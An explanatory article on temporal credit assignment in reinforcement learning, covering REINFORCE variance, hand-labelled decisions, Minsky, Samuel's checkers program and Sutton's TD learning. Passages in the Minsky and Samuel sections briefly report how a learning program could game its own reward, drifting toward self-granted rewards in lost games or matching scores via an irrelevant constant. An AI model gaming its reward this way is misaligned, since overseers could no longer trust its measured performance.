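# Credit assignment over long sequences of decisions, and the limits of hand-labelled decisions

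## Why a final result says little about single decisions

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier decision contributed to a later result. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A chess program that loses after forty moves receives one number for all of them, though most of the moves may have been good. Marvin Minsky named the problem in 1961, and researchers have restated it many times since. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) found that the restatements agree on the informal idea, but their formulas for measuring credit differ a good deal.

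There are two broad ways to deal with this problem. The program can collect many results and use statistics to estimate how much each decision contributed. Or people can supply the missing information by recording the right action in each situation, scoring the possible actions, or ranking attempts from better to worse. The program then trains on those records by ordinary supervised learning. Researchers have often called this second method impractical, though it worked very well in some well-known cases.

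### The terms, on a drive to the station

A woman drives to the station every weekday to catch the 8:40 train. Each drive is an episode, or trajectory, meaning a complete run of situations and decisions from start to final result. The horizon, written T, is the number of decisions in an episode. Her policy is the rule she uses to choose an action in each situation. It may involve chance. In this example, she takes the ring road on a random half of mornings and drives through the town centre on the rest. In a computer program, the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action.

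She gets a reward of 1 if she catches the train and 0 if she misses it. The return is the total reward collected in an episode, or from a given step onward, so here it is also 1 or 0. (Many systems discount the future, which means that they multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.)

The value of a situation, V(s), is the expected return from there if the driver goes on following the same policy. Say that she catches the train on 80% of ring-road mornings and 60% of town-centre mornings. At the junction where she chooses, V is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The expected return after a particular action a has its own symbol, Q(s,a), and the advantage of the action is the difference:

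A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The ring road has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1, and the town centre has an advantage of −0.1. The average advantage over the policy's own choices is always zero.

She can observe returns but not advantages. On one ring-road morning in five she misses the train, so the return is 0 even though she chose well. To establish the difference between the roads by counting, she would need about 40 mornings on each, using the usual rough threshold of two standard errors (twice the typical size of the sampling error). She would need that many even though the effect is large and she is studying only one decision.

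A decision can also be optimal and deserve no credit. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small task in which the first action alone determines whether the reward will be 1 or 0. After a good first action, every later action is optimal, but each has an advantage of zero because the alternatives would have done equally well.

### Decisions and the parts of the network that made them

Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* separates two problems that are easy to confuse. Temporal credit assignment means working out which decisions in a sequence led to the result, such as whether a driver missed her train because of the road she took or because she stopped for petrol. Structural credit assignment means working out which parts of the decision-maker produced a single action. If a neural network chose the road through the town centre, for example, the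 problem is to find which of its millions of weights should change.

Backpropagation is a good general solution to the structural problem. It uses the chain rule to carry an error at the network's output back to every weight, which works because the programmer knows each operation inside the network and can differentiate it. Nobody can do this for the traffic because, as Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, the learner has no access to the function that turns one situation and action into the next situation. There is therefore no derivative to carry back from the platform to the junction, and the learner has to vary its actions and observe how the results change.

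### Counting the episodes

Suppose that an episode consists of T independent choices, each of which adds +1 or −1 to the final result with equal chance, and that the learner sees only the sum. The variance of the sum is T, so its standard deviation is √T. The covariance between any one choice and the sum is 1. The correlation between them is therefore

1 / (1 × √T) = 1/√T

In an episode of T = 100 decisions, the correlation between a single choice and the final result is 0.1, so the choice accounts for 1% of the variance in the result. With T = 10,000 the correlation is 0.01. A correlation estimated from n episodes has a standard error of about 1/√n, so the true correlation, 1/√T, reaches two standard errors when n = 4T. This takes 400 episodes for T = 100 and 40,000 for T = 10,000. Because the episodes are also longer, the total number of decisions rises faster, from 40,000 to 400 million.

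These figures understate the difficulty. With exactly 4T episodes, the estimate for a given choice still falls short of the threshold about half the time. If none of 10,000 choices had any effect, about 450 of them would cross the threshold by chance. If the learner is told only whether the sum was positive or negative, as in a game that ends in a win or a loss, the correlation drops to about 0.8/√T, and the requirement for T = 100 rises from 400 episodes to about 630. However, the same episodes can be used to estimate the effects of all T choices at once.

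The difficulty depends on more than length, however. If one decision out of 100 fixes the result and the other 99 do nothing, about ten episodes of yes-or-no choices are enough to find it, because an irrelevant choice has only a small chance of matching the result ten times in a row. Li (2026) generalizes this in *The Variance of Thought*. When the environment adds no randomness, the variance of the return is a sum of contributions, one from each situation in which the policy's possible actions differ in value. Some situations contribute a lot, and many contribute nothing. In the ±1 game, all the contributions are equal.

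Li also works out a much worse case, a chain in which every choice must be right and one wrong choice ends the episode with a reward of 0. Let the policy choose correctly with probability p at each link, and let P be the probability that it gets through everything that still lies ahead. To estimate the advantage of one correct choice with an error no larger than the advantage itself, the learner must average about

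1 / ((1 − p)² × P)

episodes continued from that point. P is a product of one probability per remaining decision, so it shrinks exponentially. With p = 0.9 and 50 decisions to go, the formula gives about 19,000 episodes; with 100 to go, about 3.8 million. The reason is mundane: the correct choice is nearly always followed by some later mistake, and then its return is 0 like that of a wrong one. Li's proposed way out is to learn value estimates that build on later value estimates, an idea that goes back to temporal-difference learning.

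### REINFORCE

The basic algorithm for learning a policy from returns is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for networks whose units choose their outputs at random. The program runs one episode, waits for the return R, and changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α (R − b) Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

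The sum runs over all T decisions. The term ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action taken at step t more probable in that situation. α is a small step size. The baseline b must not depend on the actions chosen, and it may be zero. All T actions get the same multiplier, so a return above the baseline makes every action in the episode more likely, and a return below it makes every one less likely.

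Williams proved that the average of these updates points in a direction that increases the expected reward, and that it is exactly proportional to the gradient if all parameters share the same step size. The rule's errors therefore cancel over many updates, but they can be large in any single update, as the drive to the station shows. Suppose a single parameter controls the choice of road through the logistic function, and the probability of taking the ring road is currently 0.5. With b = 0, the update (before the step size) is +0.5 when she takes the ring road and catches the train, −0.5 when she takes the town centre and catches it, and 0 when she misses it. The average is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.05, which is the correct gradient. The standard deviation is about 0.42, roughly eight times the average.

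Subtracting a baseline of b = 0.7, the value at the junction, leaves the average update at +0.05 and reduces the standard deviation to about 0.22. This helps because, as *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, an action then becomes more likely in proportion to how far the return exceeded what was expected before the action. R − V(s) is a one-episode estimate of the advantage. It is right on average but still includes the effects of any luck and later mistakes in the episode.

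Each further decision on the drive adds a term to the sum. Salimans and colleagues assume that the program uses a good baseline and that the return correlates only weakly with any single action, which they say is true of any hard problem. The variance of the update is then roughly the variance of the return times the variance of the sum. Because the sum has T uncorrelated terms, the variance of the update grows almost linearly with T even if the spread of returns stays the same. It can grow faster if the terms point in the same direction, and *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) derives an upper bound on the variance that grows with the square of T.

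At least one controlled experiment fits the linear relationship fairly well. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) reports an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in which the researchers lengthened the effective horizon by changing the discount factor without changing the task. The number of interactions the program needed was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon, though the fit was poorer for short horizons and for larger models.

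Williams had already noticed that REINFORCE was slow in general and especially slow with one reward per episode, which he put down to its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Zhang (2026) writes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that common methods for training language models still give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, and that answers to hard competition problems run from 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens. Zhang calls this uniform credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter episodes.

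Two standard ways to shorten the learner's effective horizon are discounting and replacing part of the observed return with a learned value estimate. Salimans and colleagues say that both greatly reduce noise but can bias the update, and that discounting is a particular risk when actions have long-lasting effects. They propose evolution strategies, which do not assign credit to single decisions. For each episode, the method adds one random change to the network's parameters and runs the whole episode with it, then keeps more of the changes that led to high returns. The noise from this source therefore does not grow with T. On most Atari video games, the method needed three to ten times as much data as a leading policy-gradient method to reach the same final performance.

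In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same argument on a language model that filled in Sudoku puzzles one cell at a time and got a reward only at the end. With 5 or 10 empty cells, evolution strategies and reinforcement learning were competitive. With 15, evolution strategies led the best reinforcement-learning run by 12.5 percentage points. The evaluation set for each length held 32 puzzles, so the lead amounts to about four puzzles, which agrees with the theory but does not establish it.

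### What labels would have to supply

Supervised learning avoids the noise because it never has to divide a return among decisions. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe it as learning from pairs of inputs and correct outputs to predict the outputs for new inputs, with all inputs drawn from the same fixed distribution. For a policy, the input is a situation and the output is the right action. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that a label contains much more information than a reward. A label specifies the correct output, so the program can compute its error, whereas a reward only evaluates what the program did and can be given without knowing the right action.

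In the ±1 game, someone who knew the right choice at each step could label all 100 steps in a single episode, whereas the statistical learner needs 400 episodes to begin to tell which choices are right.

The best-known objection comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed much of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that when a program interacts with its surroundings, it is often impractical to obtain examples of desired behaviour that are both correct and representative of all the situations in which the program will have to act. In unfamiliar situations, where learning would be most useful, the program has to learn from its own experience.

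The two conditions, correctness and representativeness, can fail separately. Barto and Dietterich give the example of a program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings are correct but not representative. A good driver never has two wheels off the road, so the program has no example of what to do there, and one small mistake can lead to others. Correctness fails on tasks that few or no people do well. Barto and Dietterich name master-level chess and the control of a national power grid, where people can score an attempt far more easily than they can say what to do next. They contrast these with reading handwriting and steering a car, which people do easily without being able to explain how. If they are right, labels should be easiest to get and most reliable for everyday skills.

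Asking for correct labels is also circular. Calling the ring road the right choice means claiming that Q(s, ring road) is higher than Q(s, town centre), and Q is an expectation over everything that happens afterwards. Anyone who labels the decision must therefore already have some estimate of its long-run effect. The labeller now has to solve the credit assignment problem, and may have only the same late and noisy results to go on. *Ranking Policy Gradient* describes a method that makes a similar shift without a human labeller. The method trains the policy by supervised learning on episodes with high returns, so the variance of the policy update no longer depends on T, but the long horizon now makes those episodes hard to find.

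This circularity is not always a problem, because people know many consequences without having counted them. A driver understands why a closed bridge makes a route useless and does not need 40 mornings to find out. Experts have learned from teachers, and a chess player can calculate a few moves ahead. In such cases somebody has already worked out the answer, and a label passes it on with little effort. The objection is strongest where nobody knows the answer yet.

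A knowledgeable labeller's judgement of a decision can be correct for one policy but wrong for the policy being trained, because Q and V both depend on the policy that makes the later decisions. A short cut through the back streets may be the best action for a resident who will make the next five turns correctly, but a poor one for a visitor who will miss the third. An expert who marks the short cut as right has judged it by how the expert would continue, but a half-trained program, like the visitor, can't be relied on to continue that way.

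### Scores, demonstrations and rankings

A hand-labelled decision is a situation for which a person has recorded the right action, a score for an action, or a preference between actions. These three forms of data have quite different requirements.

Scoring is the most demanding form of hand-labelling. The expert gives each candidate action in a situation a number, which amounts to estimating Q directly. The numbers have to be comparable across situations and cover bad actions as well as good ones, including actions the expert would never consider. The labour grows with the number of situations times the number of actions scored in each. However, no other form of label gives the learner the size of the gap between one action and the next.

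For a demonstration, a person does the task while a machine records it. The person must be competent, but no one has to explain or estimate anything, and a drive with 100 decisions yields 100 labelled situations in the time it takes to drive. Supervised learning that trains a policy to predict the recorded actions is called behaviour cloning. The record shows which action the person took, but not how much worse the others would have been or whether the choice mattered, so a decisive turn counts the same as an idle change of lane. The record also contains only the situations that this person's own driving led to.

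Ranking takes the least skill, since people can often tell which of two attempts went better even when they could have produced neither. It also doesn't require a common numerical scale. Barto and Dietterich note that a learned score can be a poor approximation of the true rewards and still be very useful for finding the best option. One approach they describe requires that whenever one example earned more than another, it also gets a higher learned score. How much a ranking helps with credit assignment depends on what the person ranks. Ordering two actions in the same situation takes the same foresight as naming the right one, though only for that pair. Ordering two complete drives takes hardly any foresight, because the results are already known, but it gives the learner only one comparison to spread over all the decisions in both drives.

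## How the problem was first stated, in checkers and program-writing machines

Minsky stated the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of a very young field. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, calls the paper a status report, written four years after the Dartmouth summer meeting that defined artificial intelligence as a subject. Programs at the time proved simple theorems, recognized printed letters and played board games. Minsky asked how a program could divide the credit for a win at chess or checkers (draughts) among its internal decisions.

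Minsky asked whether a program that wins after a million decisions could give each one a millionth of the credit. This works if the decisions contribute nearly independently, because the undeserved credit then cancels out over many episodes, as it does in REINFORCE. Minsky accepted that some machines could learn this way, among them Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network that adds up weighted evidence, but he thought the same independence made them weak problem-solvers. The method is also slow. If T choices take 4T episodes, as in the ±1 game, a million choices would take four million complete games.

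Without independence, even an unlimited number of episodes may not help. Suppose the result is +1 when two particular choices match and −1 when they differ, and the learner makes both at random. Whichever way it makes one choice, the result is +1 half the time, so neither choice alone correlates with the result. A tally for the pair would show the pattern after a few episodes. But a million decisions contain about 500 billion pairs, and the result can depend on groups much larger than two.

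Allen Newell, who had worked on the design of a chess program that would learn, made a related argument, which Minsky quotes and endorses. He found it "extremely doubtful" that a win, loss or draw for a whole game carries enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. One of three possible results carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the best-known learning program of the period, recorded an average of 34 moves a side in its practice games of checkers. If a player has about six legal moves at each turn, labelling the right one every time would supply up to 34 × log₂ 6, or about 88 bits. A program can get more information by playing more games, but Samuel's took up to half a minute per move, so one game could last half an hour.

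### A machine that wrote programs

Minsky's main example of failure was the work of Richard Friedberg, a medical student who spent a summer at IBM's research centre trying to make a computer write its own programs. He used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer named Herman, along with a Learner that wrote programs for Herman and a Teacher that checked the answers. One task was to compute the AND of two stored bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and put the answer in a given place.

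The Learner started with a random program of 64 instructions. After each run, the Teacher reported success or failure. A success made every instruction more likely to appear again in the same location, so credit was again split equally, this time among 64 decisions instead of a million. Over time, the Learner was supposed to find, for each location, the instruction that had most often gone with success.

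Friedberg's machine solved some extremely simple problems, but by Minsky's account it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. It could do worse than guessing because of what Minsky called the "Mesa Phenomenon". In many hard problems, a small change makes either no difference to performance or a very large one, so a learner that takes small steps often can't tell whether it is getting closer to a solution. The machine changed one instruction at a time, so it kept 63 of the 64 instructions in a program that had just failed, whereas blind guessing would have drawn a completely new program each time.

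Minsky thought the more basic trouble was credit assignment. An instruction that copies a bit to location 12 is useful if a later instruction reads that location, and useless or harmful otherwise. Its average record over many programs is a poor guide to whether it belongs in a particular program. Credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, and these groups form parts of larger groups.

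Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) were more hopeful in *A Learning Machine*. They modified the machine, compared it with versions that had no scoring mechanism, and concluded that grading single instructions could help it learn. Minsky replied that even the improved machine, which started with some useful instructions, remained slightly worse than chance. He thought the modifications had only made the search more random, and so closer to guessing. The comparison suggests that scoring helped a machine of this design, but it is hard to call that learning when random programs still found the answer sooner. Friedberg himself had said in the Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* that he was not satisfied with how the machine had succeeded. He put himself as close to his ultimate goals as the man who discovered that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

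### Subgoals, graded problems and learned rewards

Newell proposed getting more information from each game by breaking the task into parts. A chess program might set a goal of winning a pawn, then subgoals that would help. If it achieves the goal, it reinforces the rules that generated those subgoals, and if it fails, it inhibits them. The program can also predict the opponent's moves and check each prediction against the actual move. The amount of useful information then grows with the number of mechanisms in the program, even though each game still has only one final result.

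Minsky agreed that complex problems need a local definition of success, but somebody has to supply it. Samuel set his checkers program to count having more pieces than the opponent as good. He pointed out that if he had reversed the sign, the program would have learned to play "give-away" checkers, and further learning would only have made it better at giving pieces away.

Another of Minsky's remedies was a graded sequence of problems. The learner must be able to solve the first problem in reasonable time with the abilities it starts with, and each later problem by a fairly simple combination of methods it already has. It then needs only a few new decisions to reach its next success. Friedberg, Dunham and North had some success when they split problems into parts and solved them in order of difficulty, though Minsky noted that this part of their work used no reinforcement. The only alternatives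 he saw were building in advanced abilities from the start or exploring on the scale of biological evolution. A good sequence takes skill to design. A learner builds on its early generalizations, and if they turn out to be poor, it may have to translate or abandon everything it has stored in terms of them.

Minsky also proposed that the machine should learn to reward itself. In his basic scheme, a human Trainer watches the machine and hands out rewards. If the Trainer can recognize only a complete solution, the machine gets no guidance before it reaches one. Minsky therefore added a device that learns which signals have usually come just before a reward and issues its own reward when they appear. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement. If the device's rewards can in turn make earlier signals rewarding, the machine can build a chain back from the final result to the first steps, and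 might eventually do without the Trainer.

Minsky warned that this independence has "obvious pitfalls", because the machine's values may drift until they no longer serve its purpose. Suppose a chess program has often given check shortly before winning, and so begins to reward itself for checks. It then starts to reward the positions that lead to checks, and the moves that lead to those positions. If the final result no longer has much influence, the program can keep collecting these rewards in games it loses. He considered stabilizing such a loop a profound problem, and suggested that this might explain why experimenters found long chains of this kind so hard to demonstrate in lower animals.

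### A signal at every move in checkers

Samuel's 1959 program had a working version of a learned reward. It scored a position by adding up numerical features, such as control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. To choose a move, it looked at least three moves ahead, and further where captures were pending. It scored the position at the end of each sequence of moves and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program. The resulting score is called the backed-up score.

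This gave the program two scores for nearly the same position. It saved the direct score of the position at one of its turns, and at its next turn compared this with the backed-up score of the new position. Samuel called the difference delta. If the saved score was +4 and the backed-up score was +10, delta was +6, which suggested the saved score had been too low. The features that had raised it should then get more weight, and those that had lowered it should get less. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of delta, and set the weights from these correlations.

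The backed-up score deserves more trust because it comes from positions closer to the end of the game, where some of the gains and losses have already happened. Samuel reasoned that if the direct score always matched the backed-up score, the program would in effect be looking ahead to the end of every game. Each practice game produced about 20 corrections but only one win, loss or draw. Richard Sutton later developed the idea of learning from the difference between successive predictions into a general theory.

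Delta only partly solved the credit assignment problem. Samuel ignored small values of delta, and found that credit then went to positions that allowed spectacular moves instead of the quieter positions that had prepared for them. He let the program reach further back until delta was large enough to count, but admitted that it could now reach back too far. The opponent's blunders also made delta misleading, because they improved the program's position even if the earlier score was right. Samuel therefore made smaller corrections when delta was positive.

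The scoring formula could also drift, because the program used that same formula to judge it. Samuel observed that the program could have made its scores agree perfectly by counting something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by including the piece advantage as a term that the program could not alter. Final results also had some influence on the weights. One copy of the program, Alpha, learned during play against another, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed for the whole game. Beta took over Alpha's weights when Alpha won, and repeated losses led to a drastic change in Alpha's weights.

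After 28 games, the program's human opponents described it as a better-than-average player. It had a good middle game but weak openings, and it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a corner.

### Learning from the moves of masters

In 1959 Samuel refused to give his checkers program expert knowledge of how to play. He ran it through published games only as a test, to see how often it agreed with the masters. By 1967 he was training it on such games. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes "book learning" from about 250,000 positions, which his team punched on cards and copied to magnetic tape. Most of the positions came from drawn games, and where one side had won, he used only the winner's moves.

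The records were demonstrations, and the method treated the master's move as better than every alternative in the same position. For each feature, the program counted the alternatives that had a lower value than the master's move (L) and those that had a higher value (H). The feature's weight was

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

A feature that was lower for six alternatives and higher for two would get a weight of 4/8 = 0.5. Samuel acknowledged that the book move might not be the only good one and was occasionally a mistake, but he expected such errors to average out over enough positions.

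Book learning was much faster than learning from play. The program got through 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual games, because it needed little or no look-ahead to work out which features to credit. It also followed good play from the beginning instead of having to discover it. The longest run Samuel reports covered 183,877 moves in about 10 hours, and would have taken 128 days at one move a minute. The labels also took little work to obtain, since the masters' games had already been published.

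Samuel used the same moves to compare two ways of scoring a position. The weighted sum gives each feature credit separately, much as Friedberg's machine did with instructions. The newer method, signature tables, put related features into small groups and learned a value for each combination within a group. After the full run, the weighted sum ranked 63% of the alternatives below the master's move, and the tables ranked 74% below it. The weighted sum had stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, so more labels would not have helped. In a separate test on 895 positions without look-ahead, the tables ranked the master's move alone in first place 38% of the time. Samuel estimated that they would choose an acceptable move 64% of the time, since positions often have two equally good moves.

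Even after 100,000 positions, the recorded moves included no examples of some combinations of features and too few of others to give reliable values. Samuel filled these gaps with estimates from similar combinations. The program also examined many positions when looking ahead that masters do not reach, and Samuel thought this was one reason its play was erratic early in training. This was an early form of distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those that the learner's own actions lead to.

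People also still had to choose the features. Samuel consulted some of the best players in the world, but found them "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". Recorded moves partly solved this problem, but Samuel could use them only to adjust the importance of features that somebody had already thought of.

In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, played a version of Samuel's program that used a weighted sum trained on about 150,000 book moves. Hellman won all four games by mail and drew one hurried game in person. The program was clearly stronger than it had been in 1959, but Samuel had also greatly improved its look-ahead. Samuel reported no match between a program trained on books and one trained on its own play, so the improvement cannot be credited to the labels alone.

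## Learning from successive predictions on Sutton's random walk

Samuel's checkers program combined so many methods that nobody could tell how much it had gained from correcting its earlier scores toward its later ones. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, studied such corrections on their own, as a general way to predict anything that becomes known later. He named the approach temporal-difference (TD) learning. It moves each prediction toward the next one instead of toward the final result. Sutton proved that a simple version converges to the right answers, the first such proof for any TD method, and tested it on a problem small enough to solve exactly.

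The learner in Sutton's paper predicts the value of each situation but makes no decisions; chance or a fixed policy determines what happens next. Learning these values is still a large part of the credit assignment problem, because a program with accurate values can evaluate a decision by the change in value that follows it, without waiting for the end of the episode. The training examples come from the sequence of events, so no teacher is needed.

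### From the final result to the next prediction

One of Sutton's examples is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Let P_t be the prediction at step t, let z be the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), and let w be the adjustable weights that produce the predictions. The conventional rule waits for z and then changes the weights, for each step t, by

Δw_t = α (z − P_t) ∇P_t

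Here α is a small step size and ∇P_t is the direction in which to move the weights to raise P_t. Sutton calls this supervised learning. Saturday's weather is the label for all of the week's forecasts, so no person has to label anything. Researchers in reinforcement learning would now call it a Monte Carlo method, because it estimates values from the final results of complete runs.

The forecaster has to store the whole week's observations and can learn nothing until Saturday. Sutton avoided this by writing the error as a sum of changes in prediction. Suppose the forecasts from Monday to Friday are 0.5, 0.75, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and then it rains. Monday's error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is also the sum of the daily changes: 0.25 − 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1. In general, for m predictions,

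z − P_t = Σ (P_{k+1} − P_k), for k from t to m

where P_{m+1} stands for z. Substituting this into the first rule, and grouping the terms by the day on which each change becomes known, gives

Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) Σ ∇P_k, for k from 1 to t

When the forecast changes between Wednesday and Thursday, this rule corrects the forecasts made on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday by the same amount. If the weights stay fixed until the end of the week, the total correction is the same as the first rule's. Sutton calls this rule TD(1). It needs only a running sum of the gradients, so in many cases it needs 1/M as much memory and peak computation as the first rule, where M is the maximum sequence length.

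TD(1) saves storage but learns nothing different. The real change comes from giving recent predictions more of each correction than older ones:

Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇P_k, for k from 1 to t

This is TD(λ), with λ between 0 and 1. The sum is now usually called an eligibility trace, a fading record of which predictions are still open to correction. The program can update it at each step by multiplying the old trace by λ and adding the newest gradient. With λ = 0.5, a change in the forecast between Wednesday and Thursday corrects Wednesday's forecast in full, Tuesday's by half as much and Monday's by a quarter as much. The word "eligible" comes from Harry Klopf's theory of learning in neurons, as Barto (1995) explains in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*.

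With λ = 0, only the latest prediction changes:

Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) ∇P_t

TD(0) replaces the outcome z in the first rule with the next prediction. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

### A new position that leads to a bad one

Sutton uses a board game to explain how a guess could be a better target than the actual result. A player has learned from long experience that a certain position is bad, leading to a loss 90% of the time and a win 10% of the time. The player then reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway.

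The supervised rule pairs the novel position with the win and moves its value toward 1. TD(0) pairs it with the bad position and moves its value toward 0.1. If the novel position always leads to the bad one, 0.1 is correct, and the win that followed was luck. If the player had lost, the supervised target would have been 0, which is closer but still wrong, and the TD target would again have been 0.1. Over many such games, the supervised target is off by 0.9 one time in ten and by 0.1 the other nine, which gives a mean squared error of 0.09. The TD target has no error if the player's estimate of the bad position is right.

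Sutton also describes a case in which TD does worse. Suppose the bad position usually leads to defeat but always leads to victory when the novel position comes just before it. The novel position is then worth 1, which is the value the supervised rule gives after a single game. TD(0) keeps moving the novel position's value toward the bad position's, and further games of the same kind do not fix this.

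The problem arises because two situations look identical to the program but have different futures. TD(0) relies on the current situation containing everything relevant to what happens next, which mathematicians call the Markov property. A chess program that recorded only where the pieces stand would break this condition, because a king that has moved and returned to its square may no longer castle. Sutton considered his counterexample unusual but accepted that misleading sequences cause more trouble for TD than for supervised learning.

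### One walk by hand

Sutton's test problem has seven states in a row, labelled A to G. Every walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves one state left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. The outcome is 0 at A and 1 at G. The learner estimates the probability of finishing at G from each of the five inner states. The true values are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6 for B to F, since each is the average of its two neighbours. Every inner state has its own weight, so the predictions are a table of five numbers.

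In the example walk D, C, D, E, F, G, all five predictions start at 0.5 and α = 0.1. The predictions do not change along the way, so the only nonzero difference is at the last step, between the prediction of 0.5 and the outcome of 1. The correction is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the methods differ only in how they distribute it among the predictions.

The supervised rule adds 0.05 for every visit, so D, which the walk visited twice, gains 0.10. TD(0) adds 0.05 to F and nothing to the others. With λ = 0.3, the trace at the last step is 1 for F, 0.3 for E and 0.3³ = 0.027 for C. For D it is 0.3² + 0.3⁴, or about 0.098, because both visits contribute.

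| State | True value | Before the walk | Supervised (λ = 1) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| D | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| E | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.515 | 0.500 |
| F | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Root mean squared error | | 0.236 | 0.229 | 0.220 | 0.222 |

The supervised rule moved C and D away from their true values because this walk happened to end on the right. It also moved E closer to its true value, which TD(0) did not do. One walk is not enough to compare the rules, however. If the walk had gone straight from D through E and F to G, the supervised rule would have had the lowest error of the three.

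### What Sutton found

To average out such luck, Sutton generated 100 training sets of 10 walks each and gave the same sets to every method. He tried λ = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.

In the first experiment, Sutton presented each training set repeatedly, updating the weights after each full pass, until the weights stopped changing. The error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. The graph in the original paper was wrong, and the corrected one in the journal's *Erratum* shows errors from about 0.19 to 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.01. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would give an error of 0.236, so by these figures the supervised rule (λ = 1) learned nothing useful from ten walks, and TD(0) learned only a modest amount.

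A student's replication, *Reinforcement Learning (CS8803-O03)* (2015), supported Sutton's conclusions but found smaller errors, from 0.10 to 0.17. The student attributed the difference to the randomly generated walks and to settings that Sutton did not report, including when to stop training. The gap is several times the standard error, so the settings are a more likely cause than the random walks. The ranking of the methods seems more reliable than the exact errors.

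In the second experiment, Sutton presented each set once, updated the weights after every walk and tried a range of step sizes. The supervised rule had the highest error at every step size, and the methods with λ below 1 worked over a wider range of step sizes. This time the best λ was around 0.3, while the student found the best value near 0.2.

### Why TD(0) wins on repeated data

The supervised rule came last in the first experiment, even though with repeated presentation it provably reaches the lowest possible squared error on the recorded outcomes. Sutton attributes this to chance variation in the ten particular walks, which a learner also fits when it matches their outcomes as closely as possible.

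Sutton proved that, under repeated presentation of the training set, TD(0) instead converges to the predictions that would be correct if the maximum-likelihood model were true. This model is the process that would have made the observed data most probable. Its transition probabilities are the frequencies with which each state led to each other state in the training set. For a coin that landed heads seven times in ten, the maximum-likelihood model is a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads.

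In the board game example, suppose ten recorded games passed through the bad position, nine of them were losses, and the only win was also the only game with the novel position. The supervised rule values the bad position at 0.1 and the novel one at 1, which is the best fit to the recorded outcomes. In the maximum-likelihood model, the novel position always leads to the bad one, and the bad one leads to a win one time in ten, so both are worth 0.1. TD(0) gives the same values, using all ten games to value the novel position even though it occurred in only one.

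A program could also build the model directly and solve it, but the memory and computation required grow quickly with the number of states. With 1,000 states, it would need statistics on up to a million pairs of states, and each new solution could take on the order of a billion operations. TD(0) stores 1,000 predictions and does little computation per step.

Sutton's proofs cover only linear predictions, with a small enough step size, in problems that have the Markov property and in which no state's description is a weighted combination of the others'. With a constant step size, the predictions become correct on average but keep fluctuating as new data arrive. Sutton proved what predictions TD(0) converges to, but not that it learns faster, and he said that no one had proved this for any general case.

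*Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) makes better use of a fixed set of data than the maximum-likelihood model does when the policy's own probabilities are known. The driver who takes the ring road on a random half of mornings might, by chance, have taken it on seven of the ten mornings in her record. TD(0) would then weight the ring road by 0.7 and value the junction at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74, even if it had the value of each road right. Correcting the weight to the known 0.5 gives the true value of 0.7. The corrected method had lower mean squared error than TD(0) on all three tasks in the paper.

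### What bootstrapping costs

State E in the random walk shows the trade-off in learning from predictions. Its true value is 2/3. The supervised target is 1 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, so it is correct on average, with a variance of 2/9. The TD(0) target is the current prediction for the next state, D or F. If both predictions are already correct, the target is 1/2 or 5/6, which is also correct on average and has a variance of 1/36, one-eighth as much. If the predictions are wrong, the target can be wrong on average.

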